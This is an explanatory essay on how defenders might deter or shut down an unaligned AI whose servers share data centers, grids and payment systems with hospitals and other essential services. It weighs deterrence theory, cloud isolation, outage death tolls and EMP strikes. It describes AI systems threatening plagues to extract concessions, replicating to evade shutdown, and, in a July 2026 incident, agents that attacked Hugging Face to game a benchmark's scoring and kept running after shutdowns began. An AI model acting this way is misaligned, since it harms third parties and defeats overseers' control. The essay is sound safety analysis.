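# When an unaligned AI runs on infrastructure that people need: limits on striking it and on threatening to

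## Threats between people and an unaligned AI

An unaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and other people do not share. Suppose one rents servers in a commercial data center. A hospital keeps its patient records in the same building, a payment company processes card transactions there, and the site draws electricity from the city's grid. Without the servers, the AI cannot run, earn money or advance its goals. People who fear an attack from it, and the AI systems that serve those people (together, the aligned defenders), might therefore threaten to destroy the data center if the AI attacks.

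The AI may not believe a threat to destroy the building, because doing so would also destroy the hospital's records and stop the payments. If it expects the defenders to hold back for this reason, the threat has no effect. Nuclear strategists spent decades on the similar problem of making an opponent believe a threat that would also hurt the side making it. But their opponents were governments with cities and citizens of their own, while an AI may value nothing except machines that people also need.

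### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019), a mostly optimistic essay, gives one of the clearer accounts of how an unaligned AI could win a contest of threats. Christiano imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. He asks whether people can then expect about 99% of the universe's resources to end up serving what people like.

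The argument for yes, which he credits to Jessica Taylor, rests on symmetry. Suppose the humans form 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, and every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does. The groups and the AI are then 100 players with equal resources and skill. None can expect to do better than another, so each ends up with 1/100 of the influence on average, and the human groups together get 99/100.

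All of this depends on the human groups being as effective as the AI, which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that people can decide later what to do with the influence, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. "Stealing" is a game theory term for adopting a strategy that the other player could have used. Making money is easy to copy, because an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and put the profits into a different bank account. Only a majority can copy certain other strategies. For example, if the AI gains by working with whoever shares its values, people can do the same as long as their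 own values are at least as common.

Christiano does not think the assumption is true, but he thinks it is close enough to the truth to serve as a default. He lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important, in his view, is the alignment problem. If people can build smart AIs but cannot build aligned ones, they have no means of copying the strategy. Threats appear further down his list.

### Threats that people cannot copy

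The fourth item is human fragility. An AI aligned with people will want to keep them alive, partly because people prefer being alive and partly because it may need them around to find out what they want. An AI that cares only about making paperclips (the field's stock example of a goal with no human content) has no such reason to protect people. It can demand concessions by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people rely on. People have no equivalent threat, since a pathogen doesn't harm a server. Christiano mentions the extreme option of putting some humans into storage and reviving them later. He thinks this would work but that the world will almost certainly never need it.

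Christiano gives a more general version under the heading of bargaining. In his example, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The small group threatens to destroy the world unless everyone agrees to an even split. If the threat works, its share goes from 1% to 50%, and the large group cannot copy this strategy. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this is, but he can imagine it being a big deal. In a comment under the essay, Lukas Finnveden traces the failure to the symmetry argument. Taylor's result requires a zero-sum contest, in which the players divide a fixed total. Threats to destroy value break that condition because they could shrink the total, and equal resources no longer guarantee equal shares.

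An AI can carry out the plague threat with little harm to itself only if it can do without people. One that still relies on technicians to replace failed disks and engineers to keep the power stations running would suffer from its own plague. Christiano notes in a parenthesis that the asymmetry may also run the other way, because machine values depend on "a bunch of complex infrastructure", and that this dependence may be a greater or a smaller liability than human dependence on ecosystems. He doesn't develop the point, but it suggests a counter-threat. People cannot infect the AI, but they can cut its power, wreck its chips or freeze its accounts.

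Proposals for attacking data centers are mostly directed at other people, not at an AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that its signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". "Rogue" here refers to a country outside the agreement, and its government is the one that has to believe the threat. A few pieces discuss the AI itself. *Lessons from the Cold War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for a lesson about humanity and artificial general intelligence in mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each superpower could answer a first strike in kind. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a model that decides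 designing its own successor is too risky, because it would first have to solve the alignment problem in secret, and flees instead. It becomes a rogue AI, meaning an unaligned AI that acts outside human control, and the post considers kill switches as leverage over it.

Christiano's parenthesis separates the machine's infrastructure from the ecosystems that people need, but what the machine needs and what people need overlap, which weakens all such leverage. Power grids, fiber-optic cables, chip factories and payment systems keep both an AI and cities running, so a defender who threatens them is partly threatening the people behind the threat. The AI can then threaten a plague that would do it little harm, while its opponents can only threaten a strike that would badly hurt them too, which restores the original asymmetry. The problem is much smaller when the target is a remote site with its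 own generator and no other tenants than when it is a rented rack in a city.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means keeping someone from an action they may want to take. In the RAND study *What Deters and Why* (2018), Michael Mazarr and colleagues distinguish it from compelling, which means making someone do something they would rather not do. Telling the AI to leave the hospital's systems alone is an attempt to deter it, while telling it to hand over its backup copies is an attempt to compel it.

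A defender can deter by punishment or by denial. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to harm the attacker even if the attack succeeds, for example by shutting down an AI's servers if it releases a pathogen. In deterrence by denial, the defender convinces the attacker that the attack will fail, for instance because the hospital has hardened its network or the city has stockpiled a vaccine. In Gary Schaub's (2009) account, deterrence succeeds when the adversary assigns defiance a lower expected value than compliance. Denial reduces the benefits it expects from defiance, and punishment increases the harm it expects. Because expected value depends on likelihood as well as severity, a terrible punishment that the AI thinks unlikely may deter it less than a mild one that it thinks certain.

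Mazarr and colleagues report that some classic theorists consider denial more persuasive than punishment, because an attacker can see defenses but has to guess whether the defender intends to punish. This argument is especially strong in the shared data center. The defenders can still destroy the building, but the hospital's presence gives the AI good reason to doubt that they intend to.

Such a threat lacks credibility, meaning that the threatened party does not believe the threatener would carry it out. Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of nuclear strategy, remarks in "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that no one seems to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he has heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would launch missiles to defend France. Harm to the threatener matters only if it affects whether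 the threat is believed, so it does not by itself ruin a threat. Pedestrians stop trucks by stepping out in front of them, although a collision would hurt the pedestrian more. Schelling also borrows a character from Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and walks safely past the London police because they believe he would blow himself up along with them.

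The defenders of the shared data center are in roughly the chemist's position, except that carrying out their threat would also harm hospital patients. They probably could not acquire his reputation. Schelling thought that a government that had to look responsible could not look impetuous forever, and people who claim to be protecting patients have even less room to do so. He was writing about governments, so extending his argument to an AI is an inference, and an AI might judge human resolve quite differently than a Soviet leader would. The RAND study adds that the effect of any threat depends on how the target perceives it, and that aggressors have ignored strong evidence of the harm an attack would bring them, as Japan did in 1941. An AI might interpret such evidence much better than those aggressors did, or in much stranger ways.

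Strategists also sort threats by target. Counterforce means targeting an opponent's means of attack, which in the nuclear case meant missile silos and bomber bases. Countervalue means targeting what the opponent cares about, chiefly cities and industry. Both terms apply only loosely to an AI. In the running example, a counterforce strike would hit the machines the AI is using to break into other networks. A countervalue threat would target the computing power and money it is accumulating for its own goals, which may well be on the same machines.

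Entanglement means that defenders cannot damage an AI's assets without also damaging things that people need. The shared data center is a clear example, because one fire would destroy both the AI's servers and the patient records. Entanglement comes in degrees, and there would be much less of it if the defenders could switch off the AI's racks and leave the rest of the hall running.

### Threatening, retaliating and stopping

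Suppose the defenders have one weapon, either a missile or a switch that cuts the building's power. They can threaten to use it and hope they never have to, use it in retaliation after an attack, or use it during an attack to stop it. Retaliation may damage the hospital as much as a strike during the attack would, but it comes too late to stop that attack.

These uses are separated on the basis of Schelling's distinction, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, between brute force and the power to hurt. Brute force succeeds when it is used, whereas the power to hurt succeeds best when held in reserve, because its purpose is to influence a choice the other side has yet to make. In Schelling's example, if jail is meant to confine criminals, its success is measured by how many are behind bars, but if it is meant to frighten people out of crime, its success is measured by how few the authorities have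 to lock up.

A threat therefore depends on what the AI knows and believes in a way that brute force does not. The AI has to know which action would bring the strike, and it has to believe both that the strike would follow and that it can avoid the strike by behaving. Schelling notes that the prospect of certain death may stun the victim, "but it gives him no choice". This is a problem for the defenders, because many of them would presumably like to shut down an unaligned AI whatever it does. If the AI expects that, it loses nothing more by attacking, and the threat does not deter it.

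The target must also have something to lose. Schelling wrote that threats of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". Whether this holds for an AI depends more on its goals than on its being a machine. An AI has a great deal to lose if it needs particular servers to carry out long-range plans, but very little if it has no stake in its own continuation or has safe copies elsewhere.

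Retaliation is the hardest of these acts to justify at the moment of decision. The United States threatened to destroy Soviet society if the Soviet Union attacked, and Schelling points out that a hundred million deaths would not have helped stop the attack, especially if they came after it. Likewise, once the AI has released its pathogen, burning down the data center cures nobody. The defenders might gain later if other AIs, or surviving copies of this one, learn that people carry out their threats. That gain is speculative, while the loss of the hospital's records is immediate and close to certain. The AI can make this comparison in advance, which gives it reason to doubt the threat.

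A strike can stop an attack in progress whatever the AI believes. Schelling says that forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as against armies. If the servers are steering an intrusion into the regional grid, cutting their power may end it, even if the AI was sure that nobody would cut it. The defender is now weighing the harm to the hospital against the harm that the strike prevents, and could reasonably accept a good deal of harm to the hospital to stop the attack. Christiano makes a related point at the end of his essay, that a majority does not have to copy a minority's strategy because it can simply stop the minority from doing something bad. The limits are practical, since the strike has to hit machines that the attack still depends on. It cannot stop a pathogen that is already circulating, because the pathogen does not depend on any machines.

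A single capability can serve more than one of these purposes, as Schelling allows. A switch that cuts the AI's power within seconds of the first hostile act is a means of stopping the attack. If the AI knows about the switch and expects it to work, the switch also deters by denial, because an attack looks futile. A missile that arrives a week later neither stops the attack nor makes it look futile, so it deters only if the AI believes beforehand that people would fire it at a building that holds their own records.

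## How an AI's assets come to share infrastructure with people

Whether the defenders can cut off the AI and spare the hospital depends on how much infrastructure the two share. In the shared data center, that is nearly everything. Suppose the building stands at the edge of a city, and its owner leases machines and floor space to a few dozen companies, including the hospital and the payment company. The AI rents servers by the hour through an account in a small software firm's name, and pays for them by selling bookkeeping to customers who have never asked who or what does the work. One substation supplies power to the building and the streets around it, one plant cools all the halls, and a few fiber-optic cables carry everyone's traffic.

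This example divides the AI's assets into five layers: processors and servers, the data center, the network, power and cooling, and the economy. This is a working division, not an established one in the literature. At each layer, it matters who else uses the equipment and how small a unit someone can cut off on its own. Smaller units give the defenders more separable assets, which are the AI's assets that they can disable with little harm to people.

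### From the processor to the bank account

Cloud providers often put several customers on one physical machine, which is called multi-tenancy. They usually do this with virtual machines. A program called a hypervisor divides a server into several simulated computers, each with its own operating system and share of memory and processor time. A container is a lighter alternative that isolates a program and its files but shares an operating system with other containers. The AI's virtual machine may therefore run on the same chip as a hospital's.

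Defenders can act most precisely at this layer. The provider can stop one virtual machine with a command while the one beside it keeps running. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* describes a case from July 2026 in which AI agents ran code inside a container belonging to one customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Modal reports that the isolation held and that the intrusion reached no other customer's work. But stopping a single virtual machine works only while the isolation holds and the provider still controls the machine underneath. If the AI has taken over the host, the smallest unit the defenders can safely stop is the whole server. That may affect fewer other users when the AI is a large model, since large models tend to fill entire servers with their own computation and may share a chip with nobody.

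Within a data center, an AI and a hospital may run on separate servers, in separate racks or in separate halls. A technician with a key can unplug the AI's rack and leave the hospital's running, but a missile strike can't be limited to one rack. Cloud providers also group their data centers into regions, far enough apart that one flood or power failure is unlikely to hit two of them. Customers can keep a copy of their data in a second region and move their traffic there if the first fails. A hospital that does this might lose its systems for a while but keep its records. The AI can do the same, because its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are a file, and a copy can start wherever suitable machines are free. Replication thus makes a strike on the building less harmful to people but also less useful against the AI. The worst case for the defenders is a hospital that runs at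 only one site and shares it with an AI that has copies at several others.

On the network, defenders could close an account, which affects one user, block an address, or cut a cable, which disconnects the whole building. It is hard to target only the AI because its traffic can pass through services that ordinary people use. During the July 2026 incident, according to OpenAI (2026), its models used public sites for pasting code and taking screenshots of web pages. Blocking those sites would have blocked everyone else who used them. OpenAI instead restricted its own systems, at first denying outbound network access to all the workloads in that research environment, and accepted that this would slow its research. Even an AI that is completely cut off from the network keeps running, although it can no longer act on anything outside.

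Inside a data center, a breaker may serve a single rack, but the utility's switch controls a line that may also feed homes and shops. Data centers keep batteries and diesel generators for outages, so if the defenders persuade the utility to cut the line, the neighbors lose power at once while the AI may keep running until the fuel runs out. If one plant cools every hall, the defenders also cannot easily use it to overheat only the AI's servers.

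It is uncertain how many buildings will hold this mixture. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a 2024 McKinsey projection that AI could take about 70% of the world's data-center capacity by 2030. Such growth might put more AI in buildings of its own, separate from systems that hospitals use, and so reduce entanglement within buildings. But those buildings would still draw on shared power grids, and much of the AI in them would be doing work that people had come to rely on.

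The last layer consists of the AI's money, suppliers and customers. A bank can freeze a single account, but if the AI's bookkeeping business runs the payroll of several hundred firms, their employees then go unpaid. An AI with many accounts under many names is also harder to find. Suppliers are even harder to isolate, since a factory that makes the AI's chips also makes other people's. In *SoK*, a survey of security risks from advanced AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) define the AI supply chain broadly, to include hardware, cloud providers and update channels. They warn that an intruder who compromises this chain can expose otherwise independent organizations to the same failure. A defender who destroyed a link in the chain would presumably affect the same organizations.

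Every measure that targets an AI while sparing the people who share its infrastructure needs the cooperation of the cloud provider, the landlord, the utility or the bank. Outsiders without that cooperation, such as a government dealing with a data center abroad, can use only less selective measures.

### Three routes to sharing

An AI can come to depend on the same infrastructure as people because people put it there, because it pays for space, or because it takes over someone else's machines. How it got there affects how easily its assets can be separated from people's, sometimes more than the layer of infrastructure they share does.

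When people deploy an AI in their own services, it begins sharing infrastructure with them long before anyone suspects a problem. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity transmission operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. In their scenario, an outsider corrupts the assistant's sources. If the assistant itself turned out to be unaligned instead, the operator could end its access in minutes, because it would have only one contract to cut off, but it might not be able to run the grid as well without the assistant. People in this case need the AI itself rather than the machine it runs on, so separating it more precisely from the machine's other tenants would not solve the problem.

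How much people lose when an AI is switched off depends on the fallback. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sorts the oversight of AI in infrastructure into four modes. The AI may act alone, act under a supervisor who can interrupt it, wait for approval before each serious step, or work within goals and limits that people set. The paper reserves full automation for tasks where a person is too slow, such as balancing the load on a smart grid within milliseconds, and it requires safeguards and fallback mechanisms. If the fallback is a conventional controller that keeps the grid stable, the AI remains fairly separable from the grid. If the fallback exists only on paper, switching off the AI also switches off the function it performs. The EU AI Act (2024) treats AI safety components in electricity, water and road traffic as high-risk and provides for human oversight of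 them. Being able to interrupt a system is valuable, but the operator still needs something to replace it.

The number of services that use the same model also matters. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. By the same reasoning, a provider that deliberately withdraws one model from everyone may interrupt a hospital, a port and a bank at the same time.

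An AI that rents or buys capacity is usually easier to separate from other users. The provider has a customer record, a list of the AI's virtual machines and a financial reason to keep track of both, and it can close the account without closing anyone else's. If the AI buys a remote site for itself, it shares little with people except suppliers. An AI that rents small amounts from twenty providers under twenty names could also be separated, but only after someone worked out that the names belonged to the same customer. An AI might rent space in buildings with many other customers just because it is cheap, or it might choose those buildings because they are shared.

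Machines that an AI takes over belong to people who still need them, so defenders cannot simply cut those people off. They must take each machine out of service, work out what the AI changed, and restore or rebuild the machine before its owner can use it safely. But if the owner notices the intrusion, the AI can lose the machine fairly easily, because the owner has physical access and every reason to help, and nobody has to prove that the AI has no right to be there.

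The routes can also combine. The AI in the shared data center rents its servers, and its bookkeeping customers have deployed it in their own businesses. If it also broke into the payment company's machines down the hall, all three routes would be present in one building.

### AI in grids, hospitals, finance and logistics

The deployment route matters mainly if essential services use AI, and Thapa and colleagues report that operators in energy, water, communications, transport, health care and finance are increasingly adopting large general-purpose models. Their synthesis is qualitative and does not measure how much of any sector would stop working if the models were shut down. They explain that this is difficult to measure partly because some staff use AI for troubleshooting, writing code or analyzing incidents without approval or documentation, a practice called shadow AI. An operator with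 much shadow AI would not know what it depends on until the models were shut down.

Sharma and Pursiainen cover physical AI systems, mostly robots and autonomous vehicles, across the eleven sectors that a 2022 EU directive treats as critical. In energy, they describe drones and other machines that inspect transmission towers, pipelines and offshore wind farms; in health, delivery robots and robot-assisted surgery; and in transport, autonomous road vehicles and ships. They find only limited use of robots in banking, finance and public administration, mainly for guarding buildings. We can infer little from this about software in those sectors, which is where a bank's dependence on AI would be.

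These uses differ in how much an operator would lose by stopping them. A drone inspection can wait a week, but an automatic controller that prevents cascading electrical failures has to run every second. Many current uses may be closer to the drone inspection, in which case operators would lose little by shutting them down. But Sharma and Pursiainen mostly propose how operators should divide authority between AI and people, and their examples don't establish how often operators have already handed over the time-critical tasks.

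*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), an essay for the research organization RAND, cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies worldwide that already used AI. Almost a quarter said they made at least moderate use of agentic AI, meaning AI that takes actions as well as producing text. One in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The survey left out companies that do not use AI and did not focus on infrastructure operators such as power plants or hospitals, so the share among those operators could be much lower or higher.

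Jackson's larger concern is coupling. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that when a system's parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack, some accidents are inevitable whatever safety devices its owners install. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly argue that electricity and communications often act as hubs through which a failure in one sector spreads to others. Both works are about AI failures, but they imply that a defender who removes an AI may affect more services than those that use it directly.

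### Agents on machines that were not theirs

For a long time, an AI taking over other people's computers was only a scenario. In November 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents outside human control earn money, acquire computing power, run more copies of themselves and evade shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute tested the skills this would require in RepliBench, a set of evaluations it published in April 2025. Models at the time could rent servers from cloud providers and copy model weights out of weakly secured systems, but they struggled to pass providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The Institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly.

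The best-documented real case came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only a few of its own staff used on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. It ran the models as agents, each with a task and a computer environment that was supposed to be isolated. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research later examined the records inside OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Pursuing a passing score by means their makers did not intend is far from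 having a plan for the long-run future, but the agents acted outside anyone's control for several days.

The machines belonged to at least four kinds of owner. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and they gained administrator-level access beyond those servers. They used the Modal customer's container as a base for the intrusion and stored material in an account belonging to a user of another company that OpenAI does not name. An earlier OpenAI notice links the attack to four accounts on four outside services, two of which the agents only read. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline of about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13, which also begins with a stage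 that ran through other parties' infrastructure.

Hugging Face acted first, without knowing whose agents it was fighting. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company closed the routes of entry, revoked credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines, but had still not identified the model, so it could not ask the model's owner to switch it off. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), reports that Hugging Face rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure. The agents had scattered code from the benchmark across the systems, and the staff had trouble telling it from malicious code, so they rebuilt wherever they had doubts. Their uncertainty forced them to take more of the infrastructure out of service, and a defender of the shared data center should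 expect the same.

OpenAI found out on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Many of the agents' runs had stopped on July 12 for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine, but agents were still active inside OpenAI's own systems on July 19. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff ended six processes the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories on an internal software server that the agents had used for messages. They also blocked the benchmark from running that day, and later removed the server from the research environment. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads of the research model's family, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model itself. It then found another version from the family still running and shut it down on July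 29.

Other users seem to have lost very little. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on the functioning and availability of its products. Hugging Face apologized for "any disruption" but mentioned no outage, and it found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. Modal says its other customers were unaffected, and OpenAI found no sign of wider harm at the unnamed company. Inside OpenAI, earlier agent activity overloaded the internal software server on July 4, and staff took it offline the next day. These accounts all come from companies with reputations to protect, and the METR and Redwood investigators did not set out to verify OpenAI's report. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is consistent with the companies' accounts, but an AI that was trying to break things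 could have used the same access very differently.

Another major reason that stopping the agents caused little disruption is where they ran. The research model had no outside customers, so OpenAI could switch it off without interrupting anyone else's business. In terms of the five layers, the model's own computation was highly separable, even though its actions had spread to machines that other people needed. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the same attack, but cutting it off completely would have disrupted outsiders far more. OpenAI sold a safeguarded version of it to the public, and withdrawing that version would have interrupted any businesses that had built on it.

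The incident also showed that defenders can depend on AI they don't control. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines instead. If defenders rent their AI from a shared cloud, a shutdown broad enough to stop an unaligned AI might also cut off the tools they are using against it.

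This changes METR's 2024 picture. By July 2026 agents could find and use other people's machines at a scale that would have been hard to predict from RepliBench's results fifteen months earlier, and they didn't need to earn money or pass an identity check. But the models were still running at OpenAI, so the people who controlled OpenAI's machines could stop them there. If an AI had copied its weights to captured or rented servers, its defenders would instead have had to find every copy and remove each one from a machine that somebody else was using.

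## What disabling shared infrastructure costs people

Defenders who cannot find every copy of an AI could attack something that all the copies need, such as a cloud region, a power grid or the internet. Nobody appears to have done this to stop an AI, so estimates of the harm to people have to start from accidental outages. In the outages described below, most of the equipment survived, and engineers could restart it within hours or days. Strikes on buildings, like those on data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, can destroy equipment that takes far longer to replace. The figures from accidents therefore probably understate the harm from a strike of the same extent.

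### The loss of a cloud region

Late on October 19, 2025, a database service failed in the Northern Virginia region of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the event from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time to 2:20 p.m. the next day, about fourteen and a half hours. The fault was in software that maintained the database's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names into network addresses. Two copies of a program interfered with each other and deleted every address listed for the service in that region.

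Engineers restored the entry in under three hours, but the system that manages AWS's physical servers also depended on the database. When the database came back, this system stalled because it was catching up with too many servers at once, and AWS had no established procedure for restarting it. New virtual machines did not launch normally again until the afternoon. Some customers' data warehouses stayed unavailable into the early hours of October 21.

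Almost all the reported harm was lost service. People who phoned companies that use Amazon's call-center product heard busy tones or silence. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messenger Signal was down for hours and that Amazon's own video and music streaming failed. *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* (Goodin, 2025) cites the network company Ookla, whose Downdetector site received more than 17 million reports about 3,500 organizations. One person can file several reports and many people file none, so the count does not measure how many people were harmed or how much money was lost. AWS's account does not give a figure for its customers' losses.

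The outage also affected other regions. For about an hour and a half, AWS's data-warehouse customers everywhere could not run queries with one type of login, because the software checked those logins in Virginia. But virtual machines already running in Virginia stayed healthy throughout, so an AI already at work on them would have kept computing while callers elsewhere heard silence. Defenders who disabled a cloud region's management systems might therefore harm its customers a good deal while barely affecting the AI.

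The harm can also outlast its cause by days. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost service in the meantime. Within a week, the insurer Parametrix estimated that the failure would cost the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. That figure must have come from a model, since few companies had yet added up their losses, and it leaves out smaller firms, foreign firms and patients whose treatment was delayed.

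### Deaths in power failures

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency medical services, reports that 55% of Spain's supply was back by 10:55 p.m., and operators restored nearly all the rest by the next morning. Officials reported eight deaths in the two countries. Four of them came from substitutes for grid power, such as generators that give off carbon monoxide and candles that start fires.

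A count like this misses most of the people who die because an ambulance came late or a medical device lost power. Epidemiologists therefore estimate excess deaths, the number of people who died minus the number who would have died anyway. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) trained three statistical models on daily deaths in 22 regions since 2010, leaving out the worst weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The models accounted for temperature, public holidays, season and long-term trends. Konstantinoudis and Riou tested them on the weeks of 2025 before the blackout, then used the best one to predict how many people would have died in the blackout week if the power had stayed on.

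Over the day of the blackout and the next two days, Spain had 167 more deaths than the model predicted, a rise of 2.4%. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 28 and 300 (the 95% credible interval). Women aged 85 and over accounted for an estimated 98 of the deaths. Over the full week, the estimated excess falls to 72, with a 95% credible interval from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. The estimate may fall because some very frail people died only a few days early, but the longer window also includes days that the blackout hardly affected, which makes any effect harder to detect. Portugal had no clear excess over either period, and the study could not establish why.

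García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had already estimated excess deaths in Spain using the country's official mortality monitor, which collects death notifications from 4,128 civil registries. Their estimate for the same three days is similar, at 147, but the interval runs from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. The excess ranked only twelfth among the 162 comparison days, and they note several similar rises in earlier years. Konstantinoudis and Riou criticize this analysis for reporting no validation and ignoring correlation between regions, which is some reason to prefer the newer estimate. Neither study had data on causes of death.

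The blackout also cut the monitor off from the registries for a few days. A government that had switched off the power on purpose would have had the same trouble finding out how many people it was killing when it had to decide whether to continue.

New York City seems to have suffered more in August 2003, during a blackout that affected 55 million people in the United States and Canada. In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) modeled the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, controlling for weather, season and long-term trends, to see whether deaths on the two days of the blackout differed from the expected number. In a conference summary of the work, they estimated about 90 excess deaths. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 27.6% to 286.8%) and other deaths by 25.3% (11.7% to 40.5%). The risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of the month, which suggests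 that the blackout did not only bring deaths forward by a few days.

New York had about 8 million residents and Spain has almost 49 million, so the New York estimate implies about three times as many excess deaths per resident. Heat may explain part of the difference. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* puts the temperature that day in the 90s Fahrenheit, whereas Spain and Portugal had mild weather. But each estimate comes from one event that lasted a day or two, and the estimates are uncertain enough that the true ratio could be quite different.

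The people most at risk are fairly easy to identify. According to the same department, 7.6% of New York households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and in some neighborhoods the share is nearly 17%. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha et al., 2021) found that among Florida nursing-home residents after Hurricane Irma, losing power was associated with roughly 25% higher mortality within a week and about 10% higher within a month.

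Much of the remaining harm is illness. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* (2026) covers more than 23 million Americans aged 65 and over who were on Medicare, the public health insurance program, in 2018. Outages of eight hours or more preceded a 4% rise in emergency admissions for heart disease over the following week. If the outages caused the rise and no other bias distorts it, they led to about 2,400 extra admissions a year for heart disease in that group and about 1,800 for lung disease. Outages can also put people in immediate danger. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* (Yamasaki et al., 2024) mentions 800 elevator rescues in the 2003 blackout.

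Multiplying these numbers by the length of a longer blackout is not a reliable way to estimate its effects. Phone batteries, hospital generators and refrigerated food help people get through the first day or so. Deaths could rise much faster once those run out, or more slowly if the authorities have time to move the frailest people somewhere with power.

### An electromagnetic pulse

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers attacks much broader than any of these accidents. His RAND paper assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic danger to people and to the US government. He covers only measures for defeating the AI that could have global reach and that the United States might take quickly and alone. He excludes both cutting the power to particular data centers and trying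 to deter the AI.

The most destructive of Vermeer's options is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear warhead produces by exploding far above the ground. *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that radiation from the explosion travels down into denser air, where it knocks electrons loose from molecules. The Earth's magnetic field deflects these electrons, and they give off a burst of electromagnetic energy that induces a voltage in wires and other conductors below. Vermeer uses a standard peak field of 50,000 volts per meter, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna and could permanently damage small components.

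A more powerful warhead does not strengthen the field much, because the field levels off near this peak. Exploding the warhead higher spreads the pulse over more ground but weakens it. One burst below 100 kilometers can affect more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area receives less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland, receives more than three-quarters of it.

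Vermeer estimates from a published chart of field strengths that covering the contiguous United States at that level would take 50 to 100 detonations. Dividing the country's area, about 8 million square kilometers, by the 100,000 that each detonation would cover gives a consistent figure of 80. For a rough global estimate, he assumes that a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometers, needs covering, which would take 150 detonations. They could not all happen at once, because each burst ionizes the air and the next works properly only after the air has recovered. Nobody knows how long that takes, and an AI could use the interval to prepare.

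Even a server directly beneath a burst might survive. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels of shielding, which cuts a peak field of 50,000 volts per meter outside to 5,000 inside. Vermeer expects that the most likely targets, large computing facilities, may be especially well shielded because of how they are built. The power grid is vulnerable because long cables pick up more of the pulse than short ones. In the running example, the attack could leave the AI's servers intact in their metal hall, running on diesel, while the homes around the building lose power for months.

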